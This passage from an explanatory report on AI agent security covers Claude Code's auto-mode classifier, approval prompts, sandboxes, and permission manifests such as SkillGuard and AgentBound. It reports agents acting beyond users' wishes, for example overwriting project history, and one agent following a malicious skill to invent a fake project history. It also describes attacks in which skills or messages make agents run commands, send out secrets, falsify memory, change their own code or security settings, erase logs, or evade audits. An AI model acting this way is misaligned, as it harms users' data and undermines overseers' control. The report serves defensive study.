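The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output. Anthropic explains that this prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to allow a harmful action and keeps text planted in a web page from reaching it. A quick first check flags doubtful actions, and a slower check, in which the model reasons in writing, reviews only those. If the slower check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the framework goes back to asking the user.

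Anthropic published these error rates for the classifier's original version:

| | Ordinary actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real actions beyond the user's wishes missed (of 52) | Artificial attempts to send data out missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second check makes auto mode far less annoying, but it lets through more of the dangerous actions. The 17% figure is rough because it represents only about nine of 52 actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, asking the agent to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't give it permission to overwrite the project's history.

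Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about the user's files and projects, after the safety company Apollo Research tested it with artificial attacks. The classifier's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In the study with 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the dangerous commands (89%), and its performance didn't decline over a long session. The testers refused only six of the commands it allowed, so having them check its decisions would have raised the total from 937 to 943.

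A careful expert would probably add further safeguards. Anthropic calls auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of important systems. The launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, also recommends running it in an isolated environment. The main advantage of auto mode is that people can leave the agent alone. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

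With the PDF skill, a classifier can catch malicious instructions more easily than a malicious script. If the instructions lead the agent to email the contract to a stranger, the tool call contains the address, and the classifier can see that the user only asked for the text. If the harmful code is in the script, the classifier receives a command that matches the user's request. Anthropic's default rules allow the classifier to block code from sources that the agent has no reason to trust, but a rule strict enough to stop every stranger's script would also stop the harmless version of the PDF skill.

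### Rarer and more specific prompts

The poor record of approval prompts comes largely from prompts that appear constantly and explain little. People seem to take more care over requests that stand out. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. Wu and colleagues found that people who inspect an agent's changes line by line were less likely to approve destructive commands, perhaps because they had something concrete to check.

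Letting the agent work freely inside a sandbox can reduce the number of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that this cut prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. But according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and commands inside it still go through the usual permission rules unless the user chooses otherwise.

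Showing fewer prompts isn't enough to protect users, though. Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, when they had seen few prompts. Yan also found that people can face fewer prompts and be less well protected. In that study, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of them beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, and another relied on a model to review them. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

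The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. But the group that set them blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the unwanted actions than individual approval did, and 14.5 points fewer than the model's review. These people had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the difficult decisions came back to them later. They personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through. Individual approval blocked about six points more than the model's review, the opposite of Anthropic's result, although a gap that small could be chance.

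A standing rule therefore helps mainly when the user is willing to choose "never", which is easiest for actions that would be disastrous and are seldom needed. Salerno and colleagues also warn frameworks against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, because the user may just be tired of being asked.

Wu and colleagues suggest that agents let low-risk actions proceed, require approval for risky ones and forbid some entirely. An approval prompt should preview which files an action will change, and the agent should be able to undo its mistakes so that the user doesn't have to catch every one beforehand. By this logic, approval matters most for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending a contract to a stranger. It matters less for deleting a file that the user can restore from a backup.

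The PDF skill could then read the chosen contract and save its text without a prompt. If its script tried to contact an outside server, a prompt would show the address, and a user who only wanted the text would have good reason to refuse. But a malicious script won't trigger that prompt itself, so software outside the script has to intercept the connection and hold it until the user answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic takes a similar view of its own products. The company argues that safety depends on fixed limits on an agent's files, network and running programs, and that prompts and the model's own safeguards aren't enough on their own.

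## Sandboxes and limits enforced by the operating system

Neither users nor models reliably refuse dangerous actions, so an agent also needs limits that apply whatever either decides. Operating systems have imposed such limits for decades because people who share a computer can be careless, dishonest or easily fooled. Pirch and colleagues argue that agent frameworks should treat the model as an operating system treats its users, and that many of the same defences would work for agents.

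### The framework as kernel

The core of an operating system is its kernel. Ordinary programs can't read the disk or use the network directly. They have to ask the kernel, through requests known as system calls, and the kernel grants or refuses each one. Pirch and colleagues match the parts of an agent to the parts of an operating system:

| Agent | Operating system | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Model | User | Chooses actions, and nobody trusts it |
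| Framework | Kernel | Decides which actions to allow |
| Tools | System calls | Give controlled access to resources |
| Skills | Programs | Add new abilities |
| Context | Memory | Holds temporary data |
| Files | Storage | Holds lasting data |
| Gateway | Network | Carries messages in and out |
| Timers | Scheduler | Starts planned work |

On this view, security doesn't depend on the model behaving well. A malicious skill may get the model to request the user's passwords, but the framework blocks the request, just as a university's computer blocks a student from opening the exam file.

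Current agents differ from an operating system kernel in several ways, most of which are weaknesses in the agents. A kernel runs with privileges that ordinary programs can't get. In many agents, such as OpenClaw, a single application with one set of permissions handles the model's output, runs the tools and checks file access. A tool that misbehaves may therefore be able to alter the code that is supposed to restrict it.

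A kernel also needs to check access in only a few places. On Unix-like systems, almost every attempt to read stored data goes through the same system call. An agent has no such single checkpoint, because scripts and shell commands bypass the framework's own file tool. Pirch and colleagues add that a malicious skill could replace a trusted tool with its own version, which the framework would then run under the trusted tool's name. They recommend that frameworks fix the list of tools in advance, record where each came from, and send file writes, network requests and uses of credentials through narrow interfaces.

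The kernel also gives each running program its own memory, which other programs can't read, whereas all of an agent's tools and skills share one context. Pirch and colleagues found no deliberate attempt to separate them in the agents they studied, but they think separation is feasible. A framework could run each skill in a fresh context that contains only the data for that job. With the PDF skill, the model would then see the contract and the skill's instructions but not this morning's email. This would probably work less well for planning a trip, because the agent has to compare the user's calendar, messages and ticket prices.

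The hardest difference to remove is that a processor can mark a region of memory as data and block execution there, while a model's context has no equivalent way to separate data from instructions. Pirch and colleagues describe defences against prompt injection as attempts to build such a separation, but don't consider them a firm boundary.

An agent framework is also an ordinary program, and the operating system's kernel can already restrict what programs do. The framework's developers can use a sandbox to have the kernel enforce the limits, rather than imitate a kernel in their own code.

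### How a sandbox limits a script

Suppose the agent is about to run the PDF skill's extraction script on a contract. With a full set of sandbox limits, the following happens:

1. The framework takes a policy that lists the folders the script can read, the folders it can change and the internet addresses it can contact. It translates the policy into settings that the operating system enforces.
2. The framework starts the script with these reduced permissions. Each time the script tries to open a file, the operating system checks the attempt and refuses anything outside the policy.
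3. If the script starts another program, the same limits apply to that program and to anything it starts in turn.
4. The script has no direct route to the internet. Its requests go to a proxy, a go-between program outside the sandbox, which forwards those bound for an allowed address and rejects the rest.
5. Passwords and access keys stay outside the sandbox. If a request needs one, the proxy adds it after checking the request.

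The third step applies Lampson's transitivity rule, without which a script could escape its limits by starting a second script.

Anthropic uses the fifth step when its agent publishes code to GitHub. A proxy checks that the agent is sending changes only to the agreed branch (one version of the project), then attaches the access token. A malicious script could still send bad code to that branch, but it couldn't copy the token and use it elsewhere.

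The operating system has to enforce the network limit because programs can ignore anything weaker. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes how OpenAI learned this with Codex, its programming agent. The first Windows version changed settings that common tools check before connecting to the internet, so that their connections failed. This protection, which Wiesen calls "advisory", stopped much ordinary traffic, but any program that connected without checking the settings could still reach the internet, and many harmless programs do that.

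OpenAI wanted to use the Windows firewall instead, but it couldn't restrict the agent's commands without also restricting the user's own. A rule that blocked Python, for instance, would have blocked it for the user as well. The current version creates two extra Windows accounts to run the agent's commands, and the firewall blocks one of them from the internet. This solves the problem of ambient authority for the network, because the commands no longer run as the user. It also makes installation harder, because setup requires administrator rights and has to give the new accounts permission to read the user's files.

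### Codex, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot

Codex, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot each have a built-in sandbox for commands run on the user's computer. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes Codex's as on by default. Claude Code's is off until the user enables it. GitHub (2026) made Copilot's generally available on October 7, 2026, and it is off by default in the Copilot app. The limits for Claude Code in this table apply when the sandbox is on.

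| | Codex | Claude Code | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| On by default | Yes | No | Not in the Copilot app |
| Files that commands can read | Almost all | Most, including files that hold keys | The developer or organisation decides |
| Files that commands can change | Those in the project folder and temporary folders | Those in the working folder, a temporary folder and any folder the user has added | The developer or organisation decides |
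| Internet access | None | Through a proxy, with an allowed list that starts empty | The developer or organisation decides |

When a Codex command stays within its limits, the agent can carry on without asking. When it needs more, Codex asks the user.

Codex and Claude Code both set loose limits on reading files, because programming tools look for settings and libraries all over a computer and many would fail if they could read only one folder. Preventing data theft therefore depends mostly on the network limit. Sandboxed commands in Claude Code also inherit its environment variables, including any secrets in them, unless the user changes a setting.

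Anthropic's documentation is specific about what runs outside Claude Code's sandbox, which covers only shell commands and the programs they start. These parts run outside it:

- The agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files and for fetching web pages follow Claude Code's permission rules instead. If the user bars shell commands from a folder, the file-reading tool can still open it. The list of allowed sites doesn't limit the web-fetching tool either.
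- MCP servers on the user's computer run with the user's full access.
- Hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points in a session, also have the user's full access.
- Some shell commands escape the sandbox too. Users can exempt chosen commands, and the agent can ask to run a command again without the sandbox.

On Windows, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox unless the user works inside the Linux environment that Windows offers.

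Because of these exceptions, how a component is packaged can matter as much as what it does. The sandbox restricts a PDF extractor shipped as a script in a skill, but the same code shipped as an MCP server can read and send whatever the user can. A plugin may contain both, so even with the sandbox turned on, only part of the plugin could be confined.

Anthropic suggests putting the entire agent in a sandbox for users who want the built-in tools, MCP servers and hooks all behind one boundary. Another option is to leave the agent where it is and sandbox only its commands. Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, released three prototypes that run every command from Claude Code, Codex or Pi in a separate Linux environment. Those commands can access only the folders and internet hosts that the user has allowed. Other files on the computer, such as a tax return, don't exist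 in that environment.

GitHub's sandbox can cover local MCP servers "where supported". *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) includes an example of running an MCP server inside Codex's sandbox. So coverage of servers is improving, but users still have to check whether a particular server runs inside the sandbox.

The products also differ in what happens when enforcement fails or somebody tries to weaken it. If the operating system can't enforce the policy the Copilot app requests, the command shell stops with an error instead of running unprotected, which is what Saltzer and Schroeder call a fail-safe default. Companies can also require Copilot's sandbox and set policies that their developers can't loosen. In Claude Code, according to guidance from the University of Vermont, a user's setting that allows sandboxed commands to read a folder overrides one that forbids it. The university therefore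 advises administrators to use a permission rule, which users can't override, for places the agent should never access. But Claude Code enforces that rule itself instead of relying on the kernel, as the sandbox does.

### Sixteen attacks on four agents

The 16 attacks that Pirch and colleagues tried on OpenClaw with different models come from a broader test of four agents, the most popular on GitHub from each of four design approaches:

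- OpenClaw offers a wide range of features and doesn't use a sandbox by default.
- IronClaw puts security first. It runs many of its tools in WebAssembly, a format for running code in a restricted environment, where they can reach only the agent's working folder and approved web addresses. Tools from MCP servers don't get this protection.
- Nanobot keeps its code small so that people can review it. Its core loop has fewer than 6,000 lines.
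- NemoClaw, from the chip company Nvidia, wraps an unmodified copy of OpenClaw in a container, an isolated package with its own view of the file system. A separate gateway filters its network traffic and keeps credentials out of the agent's reach.

Each agent ran in its own virtual machine, which the researchers reset to the same state before every attack. A kernel monitor recorded what the agent did to files and network connections, so the researchers didn't have to rely on the agent's own report of its actions. They used the recommended settings, which for Nanobot meant turning on a sandbox that is off by default because it works only on Linux. All four agents used the Qwen 3.5 model.

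The researchers tried each attack up to three times, whether it came from a malicious skill or a message to the agent, and counted it as successful if it worked once. The results therefore show whether an attack can work, not how often it would.

| Result of the attack | Source | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Control of tools** | | | | | |
| Text in a file makes the agent run a command | Skill | Worked | Failed | Worked | Worked |
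| The agent downloads and runs new code | Skill | Worked | n/a | Worked | Worked |
| **Separation of users and skills** | | | | | |
| One user gets another's secret | Message | Worked | Worked | Worked | Worked |
| One user alters another's data | Message | Worked | Worked | Failed | Worked |
| One skill reads another's private data | Skill | Worked | n/a | Worked | Worked |
| A skill falsifies the agent's memory | Skill | Worked | n/a | Worked | Worked |
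| One user gets details of the others | Message | Worked | Worked | Failed | Worked |
| **Protection of the computer and agent** | | | | | |
| The agent changes its own code | Message | Worked | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| The agent reveals its standing instructions | Message | Worked | Failed | Failed | Worked |
| The agent reveals secrets in environment variables | Message | Worked | Failed | Failed | Failed |
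| The agent reveals stored credentials | Message | Worked | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| The agent changes its security settings | Message | Worked | Worked | Failed | Failed |
| **Outgoing communication** | | | | | |
| The agent messages someone it shouldn't | Message | Worked | Worked | Worked | Worked |
| The agent contacts an arbitrary web address | Message | Worked | Worked | Worked | Failed |
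| **Records** | | | | | |
| The agent erases its log | Message | Worked | Worked | Failed | Worked |
| A skill evades the security audit | Skill | Worked | n/a | n/a | Worked |
| **Successful attacks** | | **16** | **7** | **7** | **11** |

IronClaw and Nanobot have the same total, but 12 attacks applied to IronClaw and 15 to Nanobot. Pirch and colleagues credit IronClaw's result partly to its smaller set of features, because some attacks needed features it lacks.

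Sandboxing worked well against the attacks it is meant to stop. All five attacks on the computer and the agent's own files succeeded against OpenClaw, but only two of 15 attempts succeeded against the other three agents. Those two changed IronClaw's settings and extracted NemoClaw's standing instructions, and Pirch and colleagues blame minor mistakes for both. OpenClaw was tested in its default installation, with its optional sandbox off, and would presumably do better with it on.

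Two attacks worked against every agent. In one, a user obtained another user's secret. In the other, the agent sent a message to someone it had no reason to contact. Neither attack requires escaping the sandbox, because the agent already holds the data of everyone who talks to it, and sending messages is one of its normal functions. For OpenClaw, the first result is consistent with the developers' stated assumption that all users of a gateway trust each other. It would still be a serious problem for an office where people with different access rights shared one agent.

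The results for malicious skills are less encouraging than the totals. All five skill attacks worked against NemoClaw, and all four that applied to Nanobot worked too, so the sandboxes in those two agents protected against them no better than OpenClaw's defaults. IronClaw blocked the only skill attack that applied to it, but one attack is too few to judge by.

This is probably because NemoClaw's container surrounds the whole agent, including its memory and all its skills. The container protects the computer from the agent, but it doesn't protect the agent's memory or the other skills' files from a malicious skill. A skill that falsifies the memory file can influence later sessions. To prevent this, the framework would also have to put a boundary around each skill.

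Ten of the 16 attacks were blocked by at least one agent, which supports Pirch and colleagues' view that developers could improve security considerably by combining existing defences. Four of the six attacks that no agent blocked came from skills.

The study's attacks are direct and fairly simple, so an agent that resisted them all could still have other weaknesses. The five attacks on the computer and the agent's own files all came through messages, so the study did not test the outer boundary against a skill. However, an operating system's limits don't depend on who prompted the action, so there is little reason to expect a different result. The researchers tested versions from around April 2026 and reported the weaknesses to the developers, who may have fixed some of them since.

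### Checks scattered through OpenClaw

A sandbox also depends on the framework that configures it and decides which actions run inside it. Suwansathit and colleagues examined 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw between January 31 and April 15, 2026, and sorted them by the part of the framework affected.

| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway connections | 121 | 25.7% |
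| Chat channels | 119 | 25.3% |
| Rules for running commands | 77 | 16.4% |
| Running of tools | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container sandbox | 39 | 8.3% |
| Distribution of plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% |
| Model's context | 11 | 2.3% |
| Other | 6 | 1.3% |

The low advisory count for plugins and skills doesn't mean the risk from them is small. An advisory normally records a flaw in OpenClaw, and a malicious skill can do harm without exploiting one. The counts also partly reflect where researchers looked. For instance, the first 73 advisories came from one coordinated audit.

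Suwansathit and colleagues found that many of the flaws followed a common pattern. OpenClaw had no single place for deciding whom or what to trust. Each part of the framework made its own checks, and often relied on checks that another part was supposed to have made.

OpenClaw connects to 15 messaging platforms, and the code for each one separately checked whether a sender was on the owner's list of trusted people. Several of these checks used the sender's display name or username, which people can change, instead of the permanent number that the platform assigns to each account. Suwansathit and colleagues count 13 advisories with this cause. With one shared check, the developers could have fixed the mistake once.

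Scattered checks can also let modest flaws combine into a serious one. Three flaws, each rated moderate or high in its own advisory, together let an attacker go from a tool call by the model to running any command on the owner's computer. At each step, the code assumed that the request came from a trusted part of the system, which was reasonable in isolation. Fixing any one of the flaws would break this path, but other combinations could appear wherever the framework makes similar assumptions. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation is meant to prevent such gaps.

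OpenClaw's optional sandbox had the same weakness. The framework passed its sandbox settings to Docker, the program that runs the containers, without checking them. The containers were only as restrictive as Docker's defaults, and a malicious plugin that could alter the settings could give a container access to the rest of the machine. The developers later added about 200 lines of code to refuse dangerous settings. The container sandbox has two critical and 14 high-severity advisories.

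### Why a list of allowed commands is not enough

A command allowlist, the set of commands that an agent can run without asking, looks like a simple alternative to a sandbox.

The framework examines only the command's text. The shell, the program that carries out commands, interprets this text before running anything, so the program that starts, or its options, may differ from what the text seemed to specify. OpenClaw's developers fixed three separate flaws of this kind between February 22 and 24, 2026. Suwansathit and colleagues trace all three to the assumption that software can tell what a command will do from its wording.

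One recommendation is that the framework interpret each command as the shell would and refuse any it can't analyse with confidence. This would make the list more reliable. But like an approval prompt, it wouldn't reveal which files the PDF skill's script will open, because the command that starts the script doesn't show them.

A sandbox doesn't have this problem, because the operating system checks each file when a program tries to open it, however the command is worded. An allowlist is still useful for reducing approval prompts, as long as a stronger control limits the damage when the list allows a harmful command.

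### Files that cross the boundary

A sandbox restricts a program while it runs, but the files it writes remain afterwards, and programs outside the sandbox may use them. *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* (Miner, 2026) describes research that Pillar Security published in July 2026. An agent wrote a file inside its sandbox, and a trusted program outside later ran its contents.

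Both programs stayed within their access rules, since the agent was allowed to write to the project folder and the outside program was allowed to read it. The outside program acted as a confused deputy, using the user's full permissions on behalf of whoever had influenced the file.

Developers can't forbid this, since people often use a programming agent to write code that they will run. But they can protect the files most likely to cause trouble. On Windows, Codex can write to the project folder but not to three folders inside it, including those that hold its own settings and the project's version history. Claude Code also prevents sandboxed commands from changing a set of protected locations. These measures cover files that the developers know to be risky, but not every program that a user might later run on the project, so a careful user would also review the agent's changes first or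 run the finished code in a sandbox.

### Tasks that need a loose sandbox

Windows already had a strong sandbox when OpenAI began work on its own, designed for applications whose access needs are known in advance. Wiesen explains that OpenAI rejected it because Codex may use almost any programming tool, including some nobody could have listed beforehand. A disposable virtual machine offered a much stronger boundary, but it would have separated the agent from the user's actual project and tools, and it isn't available on home editions of Windows. OpenAI settled for a less restrictive design that fits the work better.

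Skills have the same conflict. A skill that explains a company's date format needs no file or network access, but one that tidies a documents folder has to be able to move or delete everything in it, so a malicious version could do the same. A research skill that follows search results can't work from a short list of approved sites. If the sandbox keeps blocking legitimate work, users will probably loosen it or switch it off. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes three built-in profiles for Codex, one of which, "danger-full-access", removes the local restrictions altogether.

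A list of allowed domains also doesn't control what data is sent to those domains (Cornelißen 2026, *Agenten-Sandbox*). Suppose a user allows a file-sharing service so that a skill can save the text of a contract there. A malicious skill could send other documents to an attacker's account on the same service, and the proxy would let them through because the domain is approved.

A very short list of allowed sites reduces this risk. In its own configuration for Codex, OpenAI automatically allows its sites and a Microsoft login page, and blocks a well-known site where anyone can post text. A company can do this when it knows which services its staff need. An individual with twenty skills would need a longer list, and each added site is another place where private data could go. A proxy can also check more than the address, as Anthropic's does when it checks which branch the agent is changing,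 but somebody has to write that check for each service.

### The PDF skill in a sandbox

The PDF skill is close to an ideal case for a sandbox. Its script needs to read one document and write one text file, so the sandbox can allow that and nothing else. This table lists the seven actions of the simplified agent described earlier and shows which the script could perform itself.

| Action | Tight sandbox | Codex defaults | Claude Code, sandbox on |
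|---|---|---|---|
| Read the chosen PDF | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Write the extracted text | Yes | Yes, in the project folder | Yes, in the working folder |
| Read other files | No | Almost all | Most |
| Change or delete existing files | No | Mainly in the project folder | Mainly in the working folder |
| Run programs | Yes, under the same limits | Yes, under the same limits | Yes, under the same limits |
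| Exchange data over the internet | No | No | Only with allowed sites, unless the permission mode lets others through |
| Send messages from the user's accounts | No | No | Only through allowed sites, with the same exception |

Even in the tight sandbox, a malicious script can return a false version of the contract, perhaps with a different payment date, because the sandbox limits access but doesn't check whether the output is correct. The script can also print instructions for the model, which might then follow them using tools outside the sandbox.

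Under the default limits of Codex or Claude Code, the script could read the user's tax return and print it, which would put private data into the agent's context without any network connection. If the agent later used an email tool, the message could include that data. Restricting what a script can read is therefore worthwhile even when the script has no internet access.

A sandbox around shell commands is weaker against malicious written instructions than against malicious code. If a skill contains an instruction to email a contract to a stranger, the agent can send it through an MCP email server, which in Claude Code runs outside the sandbox. A reviewing model like the one in Claude Code's auto mode has a better chance of stopping this.

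Scanned contracts are harder to handle because the script may need character-recognition software that isn't installed. It is safer to install the software first, in a sandbox with network access and no private files, and then run the extraction with the network off. The script can then use the software but can't send the contract to anyone. If the user instead allowed a download site for the whole task, the script would have the contract and a network connection at the same time.

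## Permissions declared by each component and enforced at run time

Tight limits suit the PDF skill because anyone can work out what text extraction needs. For a skill that files invoices or books travel, the author usually knows best what it needs, but the skill format doesn't require authors to list this. Android requires every app to include a manifest, a machine-readable list of the permissions it asks for, such as access to the camera or the user's location. An app can't use a permission that its manifest leaves out.

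Several research groups have adapted this model to agents:

1. A component's author lists the permissions it needs in a manifest.
2. The user, or a policy set by the user's employer, grants some or all of them.
3. Whenever the component tries to act, the framework compares the action with the grant and blocks anything the grant doesn't cover.

*A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) expresses part of this as a formula. A skill s may start only if T_s ⊆ T_permitted(x), meaning that every tool it declares is permitted in the agent's current state x. Because this rule checks only the declared tools before the skill runs, a skill that declares very little will always pass, whatever it does afterwards. The third step is therefore essential. The "allowed-tools" field lacks that step, since it pre-approves tools without restricting the others.

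### A manifest for the PDF skill

Written in plain language, a manifest for the PDF skill could be this short:

| Permission | Limit |
|---|---|
| Read files | The PDF that the user chose |
| Create files | One new text file in the same folder |
| Run programs | The skill's own extraction script, under these same limits |

The manifest doesn't have to forbid anything, because the framework denies whatever is missing from it. If the framework also checks what the script does after it starts, the results are as follows:

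| What the skill tries to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Read the chosen contract and save its text | Allowed |
| Read a tax return in another folder | Blocked |
| Send the contract to an outside server | Blocked |
| Delete the original contract | Blocked |
| Change the agent's startup instructions | Blocked, because the skill can only create a new file |
| Download character-recognition software for a scanned contract | Blocked, although the user may want this |
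| Save the text with a different payment date | Allowed, because the skill has to write the text |

In a manifest, a component's developer proposes limits that other people can judge before installation. For example, a reviewer can question why a PDF extractor requests access to every internet address. A sandbox could impose the same limits, but whoever configures it would have to choose them.

### SkillGuard's permissions and session policy

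Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) built SkillGuard, which works this way for skills. Each entry in a SkillGuard manifest names a capability, such as reading files, and an effect, which is "allow", "confirm" or "deny". An entry can also set limits, such as restricting file access to the project folder or refusing commands that match a certain pattern.

The capabilities don't depend on what a particular agent calls its tools. SkillGuard translates each tool call into a capability, so one manifest can work in several agents. The vocabulary covers 21 kinds of protected object in eight groups: storage, code repositories, network, execution, hardware, system settings, secrets, and the agent's own surroundings, such as its other tools and its policies. Each permission also has a protection level:

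| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Normal | Reading source code, fetching a web page |
| Dangerous | Writing or deleting a file, sending data to a website |
| System | Using the camera, calling an outside service |
| Redact | Used for secrets such as access keys |

When a session starts, SkillGuard loads a list of default permissions. When the agent loads a skill, SkillGuard adds the entries from the skill's manifest to that list, which it checks before every tool call. If the matching entry requires confirmation, the user can allow the action once, allow it for the session or deny it. An approval for the session keeps the limits of the original entry, so allowing the agent to write in one folder doesn't let it write in another. Remembered approvals in some other frameworks can be much broader.

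Pan and colleagues write in one passage that SkillGuard lets the user decide whether to allow an action that no manifest declared, but elsewhere they write that it blocks the action. In their tests, SkillGuard blocked such actions.

Shell commands need an extra step, because a command doesn't show what the script it runs will do. A small read-only agent examines the command and any script it refers to in the workspace, and infers which permissions they will need. SkillGuard then checks those permissions against the session's list. If the analysis fails, the command doesn't run. In one test, a skill for editing Word documents had an added "backup" step, whose script would have sent the document to an attacker's server. The skill's manifest didn't include permission to send data to the web, so SkillGuard blocked the script before it started.

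SkillGuard is weaker than a sandbox in one respect, because it only predicts from a script's text what the script will open. If the prediction is wrong, SkillGuard does not limit the script once it is running. The two methods would work well together, with the manifest supplying the sandbox's settings.

The skills in a session also share one permission list. Pan and colleagues record which skill declared each entry, but the check, as they describe it, doesn't limit the entry to that skill. Using skills with very different permissions in separate sessions would therefore be safer.

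### How much SkillGuard stopped

Pan and colleagues first tested whether their vocabulary could describe real skills. They took 1,260 skills from SkillsMP, 20 from each of its 63 categories, and two researchers noted every explicit instruction to act on a particular resource. They found 1,408 protected objects in 784 of the skills, and the vocabulary had a term for 1,407 of them (99.93%). Skill authors could therefore use it to describe almost everything that skills openly ask an agent to do. The 99.93% is not a detection rate, and it is weak evidence about actions that appear only in scripts, because the researchers counted explicit instructions.

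SkillGuard was then tested on 50 skills from SkillInject, a public benchmark that adds malicious instructions to ordinary skills. Each skill had two versions, one with the instructions disguised as a plausible step and one with them obvious. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Agent and model | Blended, without SkillGuard | Blended, with SkillGuard | Obvious, without SkillGuard | Obvious, with SkillGuard |
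|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78% | 54% | 56% | 36% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4-mini | 24% | 6% | 48% | 14% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4% | 2% | 6% | 4% |
| All three | 35.3% | 20.7% | 36.7% | 18.0% |

SkillGuard prevented about two fifths of the blended attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and about half of the obvious ones. The choice of agent made a larger difference. Claude Code without SkillGuard was much safer than Gemini CLI with it, although this was partly because Claude Code completed fewer complicated tasks of any kind. All three models are small and no longer current, so the rates without SkillGuard shouldn't be applied to newer ones.

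The agents completed 87.1% of their legitimate tasks without SkillGuard and 80.6% with it. The entire drop came from Codex, which completed 40 of 41 tasks without SkillGuard and 32 with it, probably because some manifests left out permissions the tasks required. SkillGuard also increased token use by 24.7% on average.

With SkillGuard, Claude Code's average run fell from 338 to 193 seconds, because the agent tended to stop when SkillGuard blocked something. Codex looked for another way to proceed, and its average rose from 190 to 365 seconds. In one case, the user wanted a summary of recent changes to a project that had no recorded history. Without SkillGuard, the agent followed a malicious instruction and spent almost 20 minutes inventing a history. With SkillGuard, it reported after 80 seconds that the task was impossible.

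The researchers automatically approved every permission that a manifest declared, which made the test harder for SkillGuard because a careful user might have refused some of them. But they also made it easier by writing the manifests themselves from the clean skills, which left out permissions that only the attack needed. An attacker who writes both a skill and its manifest can declare those permissions. The results therefore apply best to a legitimate skill that somebody has tampered with while its manifest stayed the same, and less to a campaign like ClawHavoc, in which the attackers published the skills themselves.

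### Harm within the declared permissions

The attacks that got past SkillGuard used permissions already in the manifest. In one, a skill for handling email led the agent to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. Forwarding requires the same permissions as sending an ordinary message, so SkillGuard did not block it. In another, the agent replaced politically sensitive words in a document, which requires only the permissions needed for any edit.

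These cases expose a gap in a natural definition of malice. Ge (2026), in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, defines a malicious plugin by comparing its behaviour with its declaration. P_decl is the set of permissions that plugin p declares, B(p) is the set of operations it performs when it runs, and π(o) is the set of permissions that operation o requires. The plugin is malicious if

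⋃ π(o), taken over all o in B(p), ⊈ P_decl

By this definition, a plugin is malicious if at least one of its operations needs a permission that it didn't declare. Ge adds that such a plugin also does its advertised job, so the agent can't distinguish it from a benign one. If the PDF script sends the contract to a server, the skill is malicious because the script needs network access, which isn't in P_decl.

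The definition is useful because software can test it without knowing anyone's intentions. In the March 2026 version of OpenClaw that Ge examined, skills could declare permissions, but nothing checked their behaviour against the declaration.

A backup skill might declare permission to read the user's files and use the network. An honest version needs both to copy files to a storage service. A malicious version that sends the copies to its author instead needs exactly the same permissions, so the union on the left still lies within P_decl and the definition doesn't count the skill as malicious.

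If the manifest named the folders to back up and the address of the storage service, it would not permit the malicious skill to send a copy to any other server. The skill could still send the files to someone else's account on the same service. To block that, the framework has to track whose data it is and who will receive it, which data-flow systems such as CaMeL are designed to do.

Ge proposes adding a language model that judges whether each tool call fits the user's task. Five such models caught 93.0% to 98.5% of the calls caused by prompt injection or poisoned reference documents. Calls from malicious plugins were harder to catch, and the models that kept false alarms reasonably low caught 75% to 94% of them.

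The definition also wrongly counts a plugin as malicious when an honest author forgets to declare a permission. A mismatch is a good reason to block an action, but it doesn't prove that the author meant harm.

### Giving permissions to servers, tool calls or tasks

SkillGuard attaches permissions to skills. Other systems attach them to MCP servers, to the agent's tool calls or to single actions within a skill. Where a system attaches permissions affects which attacks it can stop.

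*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) assigns permissions to each MCP server. The server's manifest lists general capabilities, and the user supplies the details when the server starts. For example, a manifest might declare that the server reads and writes files, or that it needs network access to fetch web pages, and the user then chooses which folder or addresses it can access. AgentBound runs each server in a container that enforces these choices, so the limits also apply to code inside the server that never appears in the model's context.

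Bühler and colleagues generated manifests for 296 popular servers and found that 83.1% needed outgoing network access and 74.1% needed to read files, so at least 57% needed both. If users granted permissions only by category, most of these servers could read private files and send them anywhere.

The researchers tested AgentBound on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. It stopped the attacks from eight of them and some of the attacks from a ninth. For example, it blocked a map server from contacting an unapproved address. It did not stop an attack in which a time server's description led the agent to change the recipient of a cryptocurrency payment, which a different server then made using access it was supposed to have. As with SkillGuard, the researchers prepared or checked the manifests, so the attackers couldn't ask for extra permissions. AgentBound added less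 than a millisecond to each operation and roughly 0.1 to 0.4 seconds to a server's startup.

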